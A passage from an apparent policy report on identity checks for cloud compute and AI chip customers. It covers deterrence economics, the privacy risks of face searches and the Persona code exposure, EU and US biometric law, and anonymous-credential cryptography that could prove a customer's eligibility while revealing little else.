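Supporters of customer checks can reply that no check has to be perfect, because even a weak one makes evasion more expensive, leaves a record and gives prosecutors something to work with. How much these effects matter depends on the customer. Let V be what access is worth to a dishonest buyer, q the chance of getting it and keeping it, C the cost of trying, r the chance of punishment and P its cost to the buyer. An attempt is worth making if

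qV > C + rP.

Take someone who wants $200 of computing under a false name and has a 5% chance of success. The attempt is worth only $10 to them, so almost any cost will put them off. Now take a company for which 4,000 restricted chips are worth $10 million more than the alternatives. With the same 5% chance, the attempt is worth $500,000. If a shell company, its papers and a front person cost $50,000, the buyer will go ahead unless the expected punishment exceeds $450,000. With a 10% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to be above $4.5 million. (All of these figures are invented.)

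Imperfect checks therefore deter casual abuse well, but they do little to deter the few buyers that compute controls mainly target unless penalties are large and likely. Checks deter those buyers mainly by raising the chance of punishment, since a company that has signed a false statement about its owners is easier to prosecute than one that was never asked.

The shell company experiments give some evidence on whether penalties work. When the researchers' emails to US agents mentioned the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, the share that drew an offer of an anonymous company fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. Most of the drop came from agents not replying, and hardly any started asking for certified documents. Telling agents elsewhere about the international rules, or about penalties for breaking them, made them no more likely to comply overall. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley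 and colleagues, 2017) found, however, that agents in tax havens did respond to mentions of international law.

Enforcement seems to matter more than reminders. Findley and colleagues found that company agents in several countries that regulate them asked for identification almost every time. They also found that countries' written rules in 2010 were related to what agents did, but accounted for only about 17% of the variation between countries, and the United States did much worse than its laws would predict. These findings suggest that regulating cloud providers could work, because governments can license, audit and fine them as they can company agents, but that rules without enforcement may do much less.

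The case for records is stronger than the case for deterrence. The records that Heim and colleagues want providers to keep work well when a customer who gave their real name later misuses the computing power, because the account is in the culprit's name. If the customer was a front for someone else, investigators can find the front, who may be willing to say who paid. Records help least when the customer used a false identity, because investigators then have perhaps only a payment or an internet address to trace. Records therefore help most with later misuse and fronts, which matching can't prevent.

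Penalties are hardest to apply to customers abroad, but Feldman argues that the US government already has the tools to pursue the resellers. They advertise in public, so the government can find them. They also depend on accounts outside China. The developers can close these accounts, and the registered holders may live in countries where US authorities can ask for help.

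## What do the checks reveal about the people checked?

The records that help investigators trace a culprit are mostly about honest customers. The amount of personal data a provider has to hold depends largely on whether it runs a one-to-one check or a search.

### The data each check needs

When Larkfield's head of engineering shows her passport and takes a selfie, the provider compares the selfie with the passport photo. Because she supplies the reference picture herself, the provider can record that the two match and delete both. For later logins, her phone can compare her face with a template, a set of measurements taken from an earlier picture, and send the provider only confirmation that the check succeeded.

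Searching for duplicate customers by face requires a face template for every existing customer. If a provider has 20,000 customers on file, each new application makes the software process the faces of 20,000 people who did nothing to prompt it. The provider must have kept their templates since they enrolled, and it has the most reason to keep those of people it has banned. If it deletes each template after a year, a banned customer can return in the thirteenth month without the search finding a match.

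Watchlist screening needs less data about customers, because the central collection is the list itself. The provider can check a name against the list and then discard the query. But sanctions lists change, so a provider that wants to know when an existing customer is added to one has to keep its customers' details and repeat the search.

| Check | Whose data the provider needs | What it can delete afterwards |
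|---|---|---|
| Face against passport | The applicant's | Both pictures |
| Login by face on the user's phone | None, because the template stays on the phone | Nothing to delete |
| Watchlist screening | The applicant's and the listed parties' | The applicant's details, unless it will repeat the search |
| Duplicate search | Every customer's | Nothing, for as long as the search has to work |

These are minimums, and a provider that keeps the evidence from one-to-one checks can build up a large collection. In its comments on the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024), a US digital rights group, expected many providers to keep copies of the documents customers used to show they were American, because auditors might ask for proof of the checks. These customers could include journalists, dissidents and business people who often travel abroad, whom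 CDT considered particularly vulnerable to abuse.

### How the data can cause harm

Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, asks some users to prove their age. Gioino (2026) reports in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* that hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 of these users in 2025. Discord said that the hackers had breached a contractor, 5CA, and that the breach affected only people who had contacted its customer support or its trust and safety team. An age check is an attribute check, which needs the document only until somebody has read the birth date. These users were exposed because a company many of them had probably never heard of still had copies after that.

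A customer can change a leaked password and replace a leaked passport, but not a face. The EDPB's *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024) advises treating the features behind biometric data as permanent and impossible to revoke. (The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together the EU's national privacy regulators.)

Central storage also increases what an attacker gains from one break-in. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into each of 20,000 customers' phones in a year, and a 1% chance of breaking into a database that holds all their templates. The expected number of people exposed is 200 either way. But the attacker has to break into the phones one at a time, while a single break-in at the database yields all 20,000 templates, so the database is much more likely to attract a serious attempt. CDT warned that Commerce's proposal would make cloud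 providers an attractive target for some of the same attackers it was meant to stop.

A company can also find a new use for data it already has. *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (Kimery, 2026) describes a lawsuit that accuses Meta of extracting biometric information from Facebook and Instagram photographs for a face recognition system intended for its smart glasses. A provider that kept the selfies from its identity checks would have better material for such a system than a social network does, because each picture comes with a verified name.

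Duplicate searches work by linking records, including those of honest customers. If providers A and B pooled their files to catch the businesswoman with four companies, each could also learn how much computing power its other customers rent from its competitor. A rival could estimate the size of a company's next model from the total computing power the company rents.

The logs may be the most revealing data about individuals. Commerce's proposal would have made providers log the internet address behind every connection by a foreign customer. A customer who connected ten times a day for three years would leave about 11,000 entries, each giving a rough location. A dissident who rents one small server to host a banned newspaper is harmed if those logs leak, even if every check was one-to-one and gave the correct result.

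Security researchers have a similar problem, since many of them publish under pseudonyms. An individual who wants OpenAI's Daybreak access has to supply a government ID, which gives their legal name to a verification company. That doesn't make the name public, but a leak of the company's files could reveal who is behind the pseudonym.

Both checks can also shut out honest people. A search can match someone to the wrong person, as happened to Sergio Ramirez, and a one-to-one check can fail someone who lacks the right papers. CDT found that only a passport, a green card and possibly a birth certificate would prove that a customer is a US person. An American driving licence would not, because foreign visitors can get one too. A false match can be harder for the applicant to discover than a missing document, because the applicant may never find out that a list was involved.

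### What researchers found in Persona's code

Persona checks identities for OpenAI, LinkedIn, Roblox and many other businesses. On 16 February 2026, celeste and two other researchers published an analysis of code they had found on a Persona website, under a domain name intended for US government work. They had not broken in. According to Harris (2026), in *Post-incident review*, an engineer had set up the site 12 days earlier to test new infrastructure and had left its source maps public. These files turn a website's compressed code back into readable code. Persona took the site down 24 minutes after its security team heard about the analysis.

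Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026) summarises the contents of the site's 2,456 accessible files. Persona's software could run 269 distinct checks, including comparing faces with those of politically exposed persons and people on watchlists, and searching for bad press in 14 categories such as terrorism and espionage. It could collect phone numbers, ID numbers and details that identify a particular device, and keep them for up to three years. The code also included forms for reporting suspicious activity to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, and to its Canadian counterpart.

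The researchers also found an internet address beginning "openai-watchlistdb". According to celeste, public records of website security certificates showed it had been running since November 2023, about 18 months before OpenAI announced any identity verification.

DL News' *OpenAI KYC provider accused of sharing users’ crypto addresses with federal agencies* reports that the researchers concluded from this evidence that any OpenAI user who had uploaded a selfie to use a chatbot was being compared with a database of politicians and their relatives. They also claimed that the same information went straight to government agencies. Outside experts told DL News that the research looked credible. But the one it quoted by name, the pseudonymous researcher Tanuki42, said only that the government domains existed and that Persona very probably hosted them. This supports the finding about the website,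 but not the claim about where users' data went.

What the software could do was weak evidence of what it did for OpenAI. Rick Song, Persona's chief executive, wrote in emails that celeste published in full that the website's code includes every feature Persona sells, and that each business chooses which ones to turn on. He said the OpenAI service compared only name, birth date and country with public sanctions and warning lists. It stored nothing that OpenAI sent it, he said, did not search for politically exposed persons and contained no biometric code. Song also wrote that Persona sends no data it processes for OpenAI to FinCEN or the Canadian agency, and that the reporting forms are for banks, which file with their own credentials. Persona later told Malwarebytes that no customer uses all 269 checks and that the test site had exposed no personal data.

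The article named Persona engineers, including interns and recent graduates, whose names appeared in comments in the code. Song reported that the engineers were receiving violent threats. Their names were already public, but the article had linked them to an accusation. celeste took the list down.

Persona had publicly advertised its screening for OpenAI in a customer story, where it says it screens millions of OpenAI users a month "behind the scenes" against more than 100 lists, taking 18 milliseconds for each. Biometric Update had also mentioned the arrangement in April 2025. But people signing up would have had to look for this information, because nothing on the screen revealed the search.

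The customer story also contains the best argument for searching. OpenAI wanted to keep sanctioned people out but thought that asking everyone for a government ID would be excessive. Searching with three details the user had typed in let it avoid collecting millions of IDs. The burden fell on people whose names resemble a sanctioned person's, since OpenAI can ask anyone the search flags for further verification. Persona says that adjusting the matching cut hits by over 40%, and that it screens more than 99% of users automatically. At a million sign-ups a month, that could still leave up to 10,000 people who are not screened automatically.

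### What nobody outside can check

Anyone can confirm the certificate records and the contents of the exposed code, but Song's account of the OpenAI service rests on his word and a signed statement. As celeste points out, outsiders cannot tell whether a service stores data. Song's claim about storage also covers only Persona, and OpenAI may keep the results that the service returns to it.

Song's firmest answers concern the watchlist service. OpenAI also uses Persona for passport and selfie checks, and keeps that data for up to a year. The exposed code contained several analyses of selfies, including one that looks for a "suspicious entity". Song did not explain what that means or say which of these analyses run on the selfies of OpenAI's users. He also did not say whether the police can obtain data about people the screening turned away. When the emails were published, he had answered six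 of celeste's 18 questions fully and three partly.

Accounts of when data from a check is deleted can differ. Song told Gioino that Persona deleted the data from a short trial with Discord immediately after each check. In an archived help page, Discord told users in the trial that Persona would store their information for up to seven days.

A user who takes a selfie for an identity check sees a one-to-one comparison but can't tell whether the company also uses the picture in a search. *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed the company to require a government ID and a selfie from some Claude users, and covers templates of their facial geometry. A template works equally well for either kind of check, so a privacy notice helps only if it tells users what the company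 compares the template with, as well as that it exists.

### European law on the two checks

The EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, gives special protection to biometric data that can single out a person. Companies may not process it without a specific justification, such as the person's explicit consent. This rule applies to both verification and identification, but regulators can treat the two quite differently, as the European Data Protection Board's opinion on airports shows.

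The French regulator had asked whether airports and airlines could use face recognition to shorten queues. The EDPB considered four designs:

| Where the template is stored | Who can unlock it | Comparison | Storage period | EDPB's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the passenger's own device | The passenger | One-to-one | As long as the passenger keeps it | Acceptable in principle |
| In an airport database, encrypted | The passenger | One-to-one | For example, a year after the last flight | Acceptable in principle, if the airport can justify the period |
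| In an airport database, encrypted | The airport | One-to-many | Usually 48 hours | Not acceptable |
| In an airline's cloud storage, encrypted | The airline or its contractor | One-to-many | Possibly as long as the customer has an account | Not acceptable |

Both acceptable designs also depend on safeguards and on showing that nothing less intrusive would work as well. The third design failed because of its central control, even though the airport would delete the data within about two days.

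The four designs don't separate the effect of searching from the effect of storage, because in every search the operator held the keys and in every one-to-one check the passenger did. The EDPB's summary, *Facial recognition at airports*, puts the condition in terms of storage: the data or the encryption key must be solely in the passenger's hands. But that condition also rules out an ordinary search. If each customer holds the only key to their own template, the provider can't unlock the 20,000 on file to compare them with a newcomer's. (The next section covers cryptographic methods that may loosen this restriction.)

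The opinion applies only to airport queues, and searching for duplicates among large chip buyers would be easier to justify. The EDPB asks whether a less intrusive method would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. A one-to-one check is enough to get passengers through a gate, but it can't show that a customer has no second account. Enforcing a limit on AI chips is also arguably more important than shortening a queue.

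Consent would be a greater obstacle. The EDPB says that people must be able to refuse a face scan without being penalised, for example by much longer delays. But a face search for duplicate accounts fails if people can refuse it, because customers with several accounts will refuse. A provider could hardly base a compulsory biometric search on consent, and would need a law that authorised it.

The EDPB also says that where no law requires an identity check at an airport checkpoint, adding a biometric check would collect too much data. The same reasoning would count against a cloud provider in Frankfurt that scanned ordinary customers' faces, since European law doesn't generally require it to identify them. To comply with the US rule about headquarters, the provider needs ownership records but no face scans.

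The EU's AI Act of 2024 separates the two checks more explicitly, defining biometric verification and biometric identification much as the biometric standards do. Its strictest rules are for "remote" identification, which identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. The police may use it live in public places only in a few cases, such as looking for a missing person. Other remote identification systems count as high-risk and are subject to requirements on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be are exempt from that category.

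A provider's duplicate search fits neither description well. It is identification, but probably not remote, because the applicant takes the selfie. This is less clear if the applicant thinks the selfie will only be compared with a passport. A search by name, birth date and country falls outside the Act's biometric rules, and those details get only the GDPR's ordinary protection for personal data.

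European lawmakers may soon widen the gap between verification and identification. A proposed change to the GDPR would allow biometric checks that are necessary to confirm a claimed identity, if the person alone controls the means of verification. The EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, welcomed the idea (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They added that even a one-to-one check must be necessary, according to the law firm Matheson's *EDPB EDPS publish opinion on digital omnibus proposal*. The exception would suit a login with a face template on the customer's own phone, but not a duplicate search.

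Airlines want something broader. In *Digital Omnibus*, a presentation for the airline association IATA, Cairney and Jouannin complain that passengers would have to give permission again at check-in, security and boarding. They ask for a "one-to-some" option, presumably a search of a limited group such as the people booked on a flight, with consent and a non-biometric alternative. The change is not yet law, but member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

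### US law and reports to the government

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The best-known state law on biometrics, in Illinois, requires private companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry, whether they compare it with one record or many. Individuals can sue under the law. In October 2026, an Illinois resident sued over the chatbot Grok, alleging that it collected and kept faceprints without the required consent, according to MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026).

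CDT's main objection regarding cloud providers was based on a different law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The act protects the records of companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, which includes most providers of rented computing power. The government generally needs a subpoena, a court order or a warrant to get a customer's name, address or payment details from such a company. CDT thought a subpoena might not be enough to get logs of internet addresses.

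Commerce's 2024 proposal would have made providers report these details about foreign customers who trained large models, without any such demand. CDT argued that obeying the rule would break the Act. The Act has exceptions for emergencies and customer consent, but CDT thought neither applied. It also argued that the emergency-powers law behind the proposal was too general to override a specific statute. Robert Litt, a former general counsel to the US director of national intelligence, and Richard Salgado, a former Google security director, had published an article on the same problem six days earlier.

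The argument is strong against automatic reporting, but it leaves the government other options. CDT itself pointed out that investigators can demand the records with a subpoena in a criminal case or a national security letter in a terrorism or espionage case. They would need a reason to ask about a particular customer, though, and the reporting duty was meant to tell the government about customers it didn't yet know.

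CDT accepted that making providers collect and keep records did not conflict with the Act, but objected to those duties on privacy grounds. It asked Commerce to name the documents that would prove US status, to make providers destroy them promptly after checking, and to require providers to collect less data about foreigners and keep it for a shorter time. Destroying the copy of an American's passport hardly hinders investigators if the provider keeps a note of the result. Deleting foreign customers' logs sooner hinders them more, because an attack may come to light months after the attacker has closed the account.

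The reporting duty lapsed when President Trump revoked the order behind it, but the same objection would apply to any similar scheme, including Egan and Heim's proposal that providers report large customers who match a risk profile. The Act also affects how providers could catch a customer who splits an order across providers, because it restricts voluntary disclosure of customer records to the government but generally not to other private parties. Two US cloud providers could therefore compare customer lists with each other more easily than they could both report to a government agency, although antitrust law might restrict such comparisons.

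### Does it help to check only the largest customers?

Sastry, Heim and their colleagues answer many of these worries by arguing that if controls apply only to very large amounts of computing power, nearly all the customers are companies and ordinary consumers barely notice. In the earlier example, Larkfield's file covered eight people: four directors, three owners and the head of engineering. A provider with 300 such customers would hold data on about 2,400 people, most of them in senior positions at companies that spend millions on chips. By comparison, OpenAI's sanctions screening covers millions of people a month.

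The reply is weaker if customers split their orders. To catch a company that divides its order among four others, the provider has to collect ownership details from customers a quarter of the size. If the number of customers above any size is inversely proportional to that size, a common pattern in business, the provider would need files on 1,200 customers and perhaps 9,600 people. To catch a split into 40, it would need files on 12,000 customers and up to 96,000 people, although small companies usually have fewer directors and owners. That is still far from checking everyone, but most of the people added run small, harmless businesses.

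A high threshold is also less useful against customers who only run finished models, because they can spread the work over many accounts. A check limited to very large customers would have missed the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese developers. To stop this kind of use, an AI company has to examine accounts as small as an ordinary programmer's.

Some rules have no size threshold. Commerce's 2024 proposal covered even the smallest rented server. Sanctions also apply to small customers, so a student who opens a chatbot account can be checked against a watchlist. Exempting small customers would not answer CDT's legal objection, because the Stored Communications Act protects a large company's records as well as a student's.

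## Can a customer prove permission without revealing its identity?

Providers hold much of the data in their files because they have to examine the evidence themselves. An anonymous credential lets someone else examine it. The credential is a signed digital statement that the holder can use to prove chosen facts without revealing the rest. Larkfield could use one to prove that its ultimate parent is in a permitted country without handing over share registers, its owners' passports or even its own name.

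The issuer, perhaps an accounting firm that the government has accredited, checks Larkfield and signs a statement about it. Larkfield, the holder, keeps the statement. The cloud provider, the verifier, checks whatever Larkfield chooses to prove from it. The issuer plays no part in the provider's check and need not know it took place.

In *Security without Identification*, Chaum (1985) proposed that people use a different pseudonym with each organisation, so that organisations couldn't combine their records. He illustrated the scheme with paper and envelopes. You write all your pseudonyms on a slip and seal it in an envelope lined with carbon paper, with a window that shows only the pseudonym you use with organisation X. X stamps the envelope, and the carbon copies the stamp along the whole slip. You then move the slip to a new envelope, whose window shows part of the stamp and the pseudonym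 you use with organisation Y. Y can see that X vouched for you, but not the pseudonym you use with X.

In the practical systems that followed, a user needed a new signature from the issuer for each use to prevent organisations from linking the uses. *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2001) removed that requirement. In its system, a holder can prove possession of one credential any number of times, and nobody can link the proofs.

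### Signatures and zero-knowledge proofs

The issuer makes a digital signature with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the statement, but can't produce one. If Larkfield changed one letter of the statement, the signature would no longer fit.

A customer who shows a plain signed statement reveals everything in it. Selective disclosure is the simplest remedy. The issuer attaches a random number to each attribute, scrambles each pair with a one-way function called a hash, and signs the list of results. Larkfield then reveals only "ultimate parent: Ireland" and its random number. The provider hashes this pair and checks that the result is in the signed list. Without the random numbers, the provider could hash the name of every country and see which result matches. However, the list and the signature are the same every time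 Larkfield uses them, so two providers could tell that they have the same customer.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing the verifier that a statement is true without showing the evidence. A protocol devised by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr shows how. Suppose Larkfield wants to prove that it knows its secret number, 7. Its public number is 13, the remainder when 2^7 is divided by 23.

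1. Larkfield picks a random number, say 5, and sends the remainder when 2^5 is divided by 23, which is 9.
2. The provider replies with a random challenge, say 3.
3. Larkfield calculates 5 + 3 × 7 = 26 and sends the remainder on division by 11, which is 4. (It uses 11 because the remainders of powers of 2 on division by 23 repeat every 11 steps.)
4. The provider checks that 2^4 and 9 × 13^3 leave the same remainder on division by 23. Both leave 16.

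Somebody who doesn't know the secret can prepare an answer to only one of the 11 possible challenges. The provider learns nothing it could use, because it could have written the same exchange itself by choosing the challenge and the answer and then working out the opening number that fits them. With numbers this small, anyone can find the secret by trial and error, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

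Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's system combines proofs of this kind. The holder proves that it knows the issuer's valid signature on a set of values without revealing those values.

### Larkfield proves where its parent is

Suppose Larkfield and its ultimate parent are both headquartered in Dublin, and the provider accepts credentials from a few accredited issuers.

1. The issuer does everything the provider would otherwise have done. It checks the register entries, traces the owners and confirms that the head of engineering may act for Larkfield.
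2. Larkfield generates a secret key, keeps it in tamper-resistant hardware and sends the issuer a masked version.
3. The issuer signs a credential containing Larkfield's name, its register number, the countries of both headquarters, a credential number, an expiry date and the masked key.
4. When Larkfield wants to rent chips, the provider sends it a list of accepted issuers, a list of permitted countries and a fresh random number.
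5. Larkfield's software produces a proof of the following statement: "I hold a credential signed by an accepted issuer, both countries in it are on the permitted list, it has not expired, and I know the key inside it." The proof incorporates the provider's random number, so nobody can copy it and use it again.
6. The provider checks the proof against the whole set of accepted issuers' public keys, so it doesn't find out which of them signed.

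The provider learns from the proof only that the statement is true, so it doesn't learn that the country is Ireland. But if the proof also revealed which issuer signed, and that issuer served only Irish companies, the provider could infer the country.

All the parts of this proof exist. *Efficient Attributes for Anonymous Credentials*, by Camenisch and Groß, describes a way to add many attributes with a limited number of possible values, such as country, to a credential without slowing the proof much. *Privacy-Preserving On-chain Permissioning for KYC-Compliant Decentralized Applications*, by Piper, Wolf and Heiss (2025), presents a similar system for know-your-customer checks in decentralised finance, where people trade through software on a blockchain. Its users can prove that a hidden value equals another, lies in a range, belongs to a set or satisfies a time limit. Larkfield needs set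 membership for the countries and a time limit for the expiry date.

A company that rents 4,000 chips for three months normally signs a contract and pays by bank transfer, so the provider will almost certainly learn its name even if the proof doesn't reveal it. The credential is still useful because the documents on Larkfield's owners and directors stay with the issuer. Anonymity is more plausible for a small account paid for with a prepaid voucher.

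### Recognising, excluding and tracing a customer

A provider that receives only the proof cannot recognise a banned customer who returns, notice that an issuer has withdrawn a credential, or help investigators identify a customer who misused the computing power. Cryptographers have methods for doing each of these, but every method takes away some of the customer's privacy.

To recognise a returning customer, the provider can require a pseudonym that is fixed for that provider. Larkfield's software turns the provider's name into a number h and raises it to the power of Larkfield's secret key x:

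pseudonym = h^x

In the toy system above, with a secret of 7, a provider whose number is 3 would see the pseudonym 2, and one whose number is 4 would see 8. Larkfield proves in zero knowledge that it used the key in its credential, so it can't choose a different pseudonym for a second account. With real key sizes, two providers can't tell whether their pseudonyms belong to the same customer.

This lets a provider enforce one account per credential, a usage limit or a permanent ban. But the provider can also link everything Larkfield does there, so a single invoice with Larkfield's name on it reveals whose history it is. If the provider adds the month to its own name before the calculation, the pseudonym changes monthly. That shortens the history the provider can link, but a ban then lasts only until the end of the month.

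The provider no longer has to search its customers' faces for duplicates, so it doesn't need to hold face templates. The issuer still has to make sure that nobody gets two credentials. Chaum proposed that an "is-a-person" organisation do this by taking each applicant's thumbprint and checking that it wasn't already on file. He thought the collection posed little danger because the organisation couldn't link the prints with anything. His argument is weaker for an issuer that also checks passports, since it would know whose print each one is.

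To show that the issuer has not withdrawn its credential, Larkfield has to prove that the credential's number is not on the list of withdrawn numbers. In one method, the issuer sorts the list and signs each pair of neighbouring numbers. Suppose that 3,310 and 7,755 are neighbours on the list and Larkfield's number is 5,120. Larkfield proves that it holds a signed pair and that its own number lies between the two, without revealing any of the three numbers. Since no withdrawn number lies between two neighbours, this proves that Larkfield's number is not on the list. The issuer has to date the pairs and sign new ones whenever the list changes, because otherwise Larkfield could use an old pair after its credential was withdrawn.

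Sanctions lists don't suit this method because they contain names, and the proof compares values exactly. If an official had misspelt a sanctioned company's name, the company could truthfully prove that its own name wasn't on the list. It is better for the issuer to search the list, have a person review possible matches and sign a statement that Larkfield isn't listed. Chaum similarly proposed that central bodies confirm that a person had no "negative" credentials, his term for facts that people would rather not show. If the statement were valid for a week, a company sanctioned during that week could keep its access until the statement expired, which sanctions law may not allow.

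To let misuse be traced, Larkfield can put its identity in escrow. It encrypts its name with the public key of an authority, such as a court, and proves that the encrypted name is the one in its credential. The provider stores the encrypted name but can't read it. In Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's version, the holder can specify the conditions under which the authority may open it, and several bodies can share the authority's role. Suppose three bodies each hold part of the key, any two parts are enough to open an identity, and each body has a 5% chance of losing its part to an attacker. If the losses are independent, the attacker has about a 0.7% chance of being able to open every identity, compared with 5% if a single body holds the whole key.

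| Addition | What the provider can do | What the customer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonym fixed per provider | Enforce bans and limits on one customer | The provider can link all its activity there |
| Proof of absence from a withdrawal list | Refuse withdrawn credentials | Little, but its software needs regular updates from the issuer |
| Short-lived "not listed" statement | Screen for sanctions without seeing a name | The issuer screens it repeatedly and knows that its credential is in use |
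| Escrowed identity | Help investigators trace a misuse | Its anonymity depends on whoever holds the keys |

### A limit that covers several providers

The businesswoman with four companies got 1,200 chips despite a limit of 1,000 by splitting her orders between providers A and B. Suppose an issuer traces all four companies to her and gives her a single credential. She then rents 600 chips from A under one pseudonym and 600 from B under another.

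Two unrelated customers, one renting 600 chips from A and the other renting 600 from B, would leave the same records as the businesswoman, with one pseudonym and 600 chips at each provider. If nobody can link the pseudonyms, nobody can use these records to catch her without also accusing the two honest customers. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), a proposal for websites that admit only visitors whom a person vouches for, reaches the same conclusion about counting visitors. If several sites add up their counts, the total includes each person once for every site they visited, and nobody can correct it without linking the sites.

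The simplest solution is a shared pseudonym, which the customer has to use with every provider. The providers can then add up the orders, but each may also learn how many chips the customer rents from its competitors.

A trusted counter reveals less. It could give each owner ten digital tokens a month, each good for 100 chips until the month ends. To keep the counter from recognising the tokens later, the customer uses a blind signature, another of Chaum's inventions. Let the counter's public key be the numbers n and e, and its private key d. The customer chooses a token number m and a random number r, and sends the counter m × r^e. The counter signs by raising this to the power d. Because r^(ed) is equal to r when one keeps only remainders on division by n,

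(m × r^e)^d = m^d × r.

The customer divides by r and is left with m^d, a valid signature on a number that the counter has never seen.

The businesswoman needs twelve tokens for 1,200 chips, six at each site, and has only ten. A and B must share a list of spent tokens, or she could use the same six at both. In Porcelli's design, sites keep no such list, and a visitor can use a token once at every site, so the design can guarantee only a limit per site. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya offer a harsher deterrent for credentials meant to work once. If the holder shows one twice, the verifier can then use all of the holder's credentials. This detects the breach only afterwards, when somebody compares the two uses.

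Tokens reduce the linking but don't eliminate it. The counter has to recognise each owner to refuse an eleventh token, so it learns how many chips each one wants, though not where they rent them. With only a few hundred large customers, timing may reveal that too. If the counter issues ten tokens one morning and A receives ten in the afternoon, it is easy to guess whose they are. Porcelli addresses the same problem by having users collect their tokens well before they need them.

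Chaum described a comparable scheme for consumer credit in 1985. A clearing house would issue credentials worth $100 of credit each, and the customer would return proof of repayment without revealing which shop had given the credit. A chip counter could work the same way, and a provider's proof that a rental has ended would entitle the customer to a new token.

### What people can use in late 2026

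The European Union has the largest project. Its law requires every member state to offer residents a digital identity wallet, a phone app that stores signed documents such as identity cards and driving licences, by 24 December 2026. Most countries will miss that deadline. The EU's cybersecurity agency found that no wallet had been deployed or certified by early 2026, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) counted three countries that had delivered one. A Latvian official said practically no country would meet the deadline, partly because the European Commission was still working on the certification requirements, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2 December 2026). Germany will launch its wallet on 2 January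 with about 40 partners, according to Liang's *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’* (2026).

EU digital identity wallets use selective disclosure with separately scrambled attributes, as *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) explains. To stop verifiers from recognising a repeated signature, the issuer can supply a batch of copies of a credential, each with its own key, and the wallet uses each copy once. The issuer and verifier can still trace a user if they work together, because the issuer knows who received each copy. Rufini and Visconti (2026), in *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture*, note that credentials of this type can't fully prevent such tracing, so the EU relies on audits and organisational rules to deter it. Digital rights groups have warned that the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallets could make Europeans easier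 to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

Zero-knowledge proofs would close this gap. Porcelli reports that Google's Longfellow software can prove possession of a valid wallet document in under a second on a phone, without issuers having to change anything. The Commission has published a specification that includes it, but the Commission's reference wallet app does not turn it on.

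The wallets also lack a pseudonym that could enforce a limit. The law requires them to be able to generate a pseudonym for a particular service, but the current design lets users hold several at the same service, or delete one and get another. The wallet's technical framework lists a pseudonym that limits each person as a long-term need.

From 24 December, only registered organisations may request data from a wallet, and the wallet is meant to reject requests that go beyond the registration. A cloud provider in Frankfurt would therefore have to declare in advance which attributes it will request. EU rules define a set of identity data for companies as well as people, but Larkfield would probably need a separate credential, from somebody who had traced its owners, to prove where its ultimate parent is.

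Google has gone furthest in putting zero-knowledge proofs into a consumer product. It added them to Google Wallet in April 2025 for proving age, according to Engadget's *Google Wallet ID passes will be available in select EU states*. In July 2025, the German savings banks, which have more than 50 million customers, announced an age check based on Google's system (Stapelberg, 2025, *We are announcing Sparkasse as our first national credential partner*). In September 2026, Google donated Longfellow to a foundation so that it would no longer control the software alone (Shelat, 2026, *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation*).

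Proving a person's age is an attribute check, like proving where a company's parent is located, so these age-check products show that the cryptography is fast enough for ordinary phones. An age proof is easier to keep accurate, though, because someone over 18 stays over 18, while a company's parent can change.

For companies, the nearest equivalent is the verifiable Legal Entity Identifier, or vLEI. It is a signed digital version of the 20-character code that banks and regulators already use to tell companies apart, under a system overseen by the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation. A company with a vLEI can also arrange credentials that state its staff's roles, so Larkfield's head of engineering could prove her position without a telephone call to the company. This helps show that she has authority to act for Larkfield, which an ordinary passport check does not. The vLEI does little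 for anonymity, because the code leads to a public record of the company's name and address. The record may also name the ultimate parent, but the parent is defined as the entity whose accounts include the company's, and companies can decline to report one for certain reasons.

Personhood credentials are still mainly a proposal. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) suggest that governments or other trusted bodies issue people a credential that proves only that they are human. Each issuer gives a person at most one. The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody can link the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer cooperate. A service can then allow one account per person and keep banned users out.

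A personhood credential can't show where a company's parent is based, so it would not help with the export rule. It would be more useful to AI developers trying to prevent mass account creation. If Anthropic had required credentials, the operators of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts it found would have needed thousands of real people to lend them theirs. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers so that no single body has too much power, but someone who qualifies with three issuers could have three accounts at any service that accepts all of them.

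### Can the provider trust the issuer?

Anonymous credentials hide customers' identities from providers, but the issuer still has to identify every customer. Piper and colleagues assume that the issuer is honest. If Larkfield rents from four providers, only the issuer holds its file, rather than all four providers, which leaves fewer copies to steal. But the issuer holds files on every provider's customers, so a single break-in exposes more of them.

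A shared issuer also changes the effect of mistakes. Suppose a careful check lets through 10% of dishonest companies. If four providers each run an independent check, a dishonest company has a 34% chance of getting past at least one of them (1 − 0.9^4). With one shared issuer, the chance is 10%, but a company that passes gains access to all four providers.

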